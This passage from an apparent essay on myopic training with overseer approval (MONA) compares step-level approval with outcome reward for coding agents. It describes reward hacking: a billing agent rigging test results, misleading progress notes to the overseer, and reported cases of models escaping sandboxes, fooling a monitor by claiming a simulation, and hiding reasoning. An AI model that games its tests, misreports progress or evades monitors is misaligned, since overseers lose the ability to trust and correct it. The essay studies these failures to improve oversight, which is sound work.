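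The 4-point figure covers only the overseer's errors. If training leaves the agent one point short of the best it could do on each stretch, the whole task can lose up to another ten points. Expecting scores to be accurate to 0.002 is unrealistic. If they are off by 0.02, the worst-case loss from the overseer's errors rises from 4 points to 40.

The largest error probably grows with the length of the stretch too. An agent can reach far more positions in 50 steps than in one step, so it has more chances to find a position that the overseer badly overrates. The largest of 10,000 independent, normally distributed errors averages about 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for the largest of 100.

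### Hacks that fit inside a stretch

Longer stretches weaken the protection against cheating in the same way as larger steps do. Training can reward the trick with the list of correct totals if the agent carries out both parts within one stretch and the overseer doesn't notice.

Training also rewards manipulating the overseer again. An over-optimistic progress note at step 90 raises the score at the end of its stretch, so training reinforces it, though the note still gets no credit for raising the scores of later stretches. An overseer who judges only the state of the project at the end of a stretch would also miss actions that leave no trace there, such as sending customer records to an outside server.

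Reading the agent's whole account of a stretch of work may not help an overseer. In 2026, Anthropic investigated cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had broken into real systems, in some cases while claiming to be in a simulation. It found that one of its new types of monitor would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. When separate copies of the model were shown single outputs from the run without the preceding context, they were much more likely to take them as evidence of a real system. An overseer of long stretches might therefore do better to examine the project's files and the riskiest commands separately before reading the agent's explanation.

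### Varying the horizon in Camera Dropbox

In the Camera Dropbox game, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's behaviour exactly for horizons from one move up to the whole game. With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of one move. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera in more of the starting positions.

They then added random errors to the approval, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in one version. A move in the wrong direction forces the agent to make about two extra moves, which loses it 0.02 points. An overseer with errors that large would rate a right move above a wrong one only about 51% of the time. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to play well, presumably because the longer horizon included the real reward for delivering a box. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without any hacking at some horizon.

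This safe range probably exists because hacking the game takes more moves than playing it honestly. The researchers also built a version with four partly transparent boxes, in which the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. The researchers point out that developers won't know in practice how complicated a hack is and would have to choose a conservative horizon.

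In software, the hack may take fewer steps than the honest solution. The billing agent needs hundreds of steps for an honest repair, but it could move the list and run the billing program in two. Any horizon long enough for the agent to learn the repair from the test result alone would then also allow the hack. The overseer's scores would have to guide most of the repair, and the agent would lose reliability wherever those scores were poor.

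Very noisy approval can also be worse than none. Without approval, the agent avoided hacking better, although it needed a longer horizon to solve the game. The errors may have acted as false rewards for certain positions, which an agent that looks several moves ahead can seek out. The agent could do this because the experiment added approval to the reward for every move in the window, whereas the formula counts it once, at the end. The experiment is therefore only an approximate test of the ten-stretch design.

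A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the other, would produce these totals. The two-step agent avoids the −10 and so never reaches the 100. Something similar could happen in the billing repair if a boundary fell in the middle of a rewrite that breaks 30 tests before fixing them. An overseer who did not understand the plan would give the unfinished rewrite a low score, and the agent would learn to avoid large rewrites. Placing boundaries at natural stopping points, such as the end of a subgoal, would reduce this problem.

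### How much may the overseer know about results?

A developer can base approval on more information about results instead of lengthening the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe. The last column shows how each might treat the billing agent's move at step 120.

| | How the overseer scores a step | Score for moving the list of correct totals |
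|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task itself | Low, because the overseer has no use for the move |
| 2 | Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does | Low, unless the agent's explanation is convincing |
| 3 | Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Possibly high, because traders may foresee that the tests will pass |
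| 4 | Finishes the task itself, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward | High if the overseer runs the billing program and overwrites the list without noticing |
| 5 | Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | High if the agent carries out the trick there |
| 6 | Lets the real attempt run to the end and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | High, as in outcome training |

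The agent's measured reward should rise towards the bottom of the table, because the approval there reflects more of what works. The risk of multi-step hacking should rise too, and in the MONA experiments such hacking returned when approval was based on rolled-out results. Farquhar and colleagues leave it to future work to compare all six methods in a realistic setting.

Coding agents already train on copies of a project, so for them the fifth method, which finishes the task in a simulator, amounts to ordinary outcome training. A simulator offers some protection only when it differs from the real environment, because the agent then has no incentive to exploit features that the simulator lacks.

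A developer might instead train the overseer on the results of past attempts and have it score new steps without seeing their outcomes. This would weaken the safety benefit. For example, if 90% of past attempts that moved the list passed the tests, compared with 50% of the others, an overseer trained to predict test results would learn to score that move at about 0.9.

The developer could train the overseer on tests that the agent cannot change, where the trick fails. But outcome training on the same tests would also stop rewarding the trick, without relying on an overseer's guesses. Approval has a clearer advantage when nobody can write such tests.

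### Different rewards for different tasks

Rohin Shah said in a 2025 online discussion that he didn't think he would ever have told developers not to use outcome reward on short tasks with verifiable results. He cares much more about the choice between outcomes and approval on long tasks whose results are hard to judge. A mixed design based on this distinction could use test results to train an agent to fix a failing function, and an overseer's scores to train it to plan a year's research.

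The loss in reliability might be small, because outcome reward helps less when nobody can check the outcome well, as with DeepSeek's writing tasks. But Shah's line doesn't settle cases in the middle, such as the billing repair, which is long but can be checked by a program. Most of the measured gains from outcome training come from tasks like that. Using approval on all long tasks would put those gains at risk, but using it only on vague tasks would leave the agent free to learn 500-step hacks of the tests.

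Skills learned from short tasks may not make up the difference, since DeepSeek's gains on short problems did not carry over to software repair.

Bad habits learned in training might still carry over to other settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could cheat. Afterwards, in simulated scenarios, the model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long sequences of potentially harmful actions to complete a task.

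The experiment used only flawed environments, so its results exaggerate what an ordinary mixture would do. It also did not compare short tasks with long ones. But it gives developers reason to doubt that hacks learned on short tasks would stay confined to those tasks. If the hacks spread to long tasks, the overseer would have to notice them before approval could train them out.

Another participant in the 2025 discussion thought that researchers should explore process-based and outcome-based training separately, that mixing them would be bad, and that process-based training would not be competitive. The comment gave no reasons. One possible reason to avoid mixing them is that it would be hard to tell which reward had taught the agent a given behaviour.

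### Would developers use any of this?

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems and recommended trying better monitoring for reward hacking first. But they said a developer may need MONA sooner if it cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and does not trust its monitor to catch them all. They also warned against training over the full horizon when the reward includes a monitor, unless the developer is willing to accept an agent that hides its reasoning.

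Their advice relied on developers being able to repair flawed rewards. Among other things, people must be able to tell when an attempt has gone wrong and design a fix in time to prevent serious damage, without breaking the agent.

Anthropic's account of its training suggests that these conditions held only partly by 2026. In February, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking, including notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. By spring, it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped changing them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers still dismissed some warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, so repairing rewards remains useful.

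In August, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier to detect attempts to escape the sandbox, adjusted the classifier so that training would not teach the model to evade it, and then resumed most of the training. The post explains how Anthropic finds and repairs flawed environments and adds training meant to improve the model's conduct, but it does not mention shorter optimization horizons or step-level approval.

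OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had kept a significant number of workloads for its Astra models paused until they met stricter security requirements, and that it had expanded its monitoring of models' private reasoning. Measures like these limit what an agent can do and help people notice what it does, but they don't change the incentives of outcome reward.

Some of the resistance to process-based training came from safety concerns. Shah recalled that many people at OpenAI preferred outcome reward because they did not want training to put pressure on a model's reasoning. If an overseer scores the reasoning behind each step, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and people could then no longer rely on it to reveal bad intentions. An overseer could score only the agent's commands and public explanations, but a developer would have to enforce this carefully. Anthropic discovered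 that it had accidentally trained on private reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

Shah also estimated that perhaps five to ten of the thousands of people at Google DeepMind had been keen on process-based training for safety reasons. He saw signs that developers would keep using outcome reward even on long, vague tasks, but did not consider the question settled.

Developers could begin by using approval only in environments they know to be flawed. In the invented figures used earlier, approval raises honest success by 30 points on tasks where cheating is rewarded and lowers it by 5 points elsewhere. If cheating is rewarded in 10% of tasks, switching all training to approval would lower honest success by 1.5 points on average, while switching only that 10% would raise it by 3 points. An overseer could also give credit for honest work on a task that nobody can complete without cheating, whereas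 outcome reward could only reinforce the cheating.
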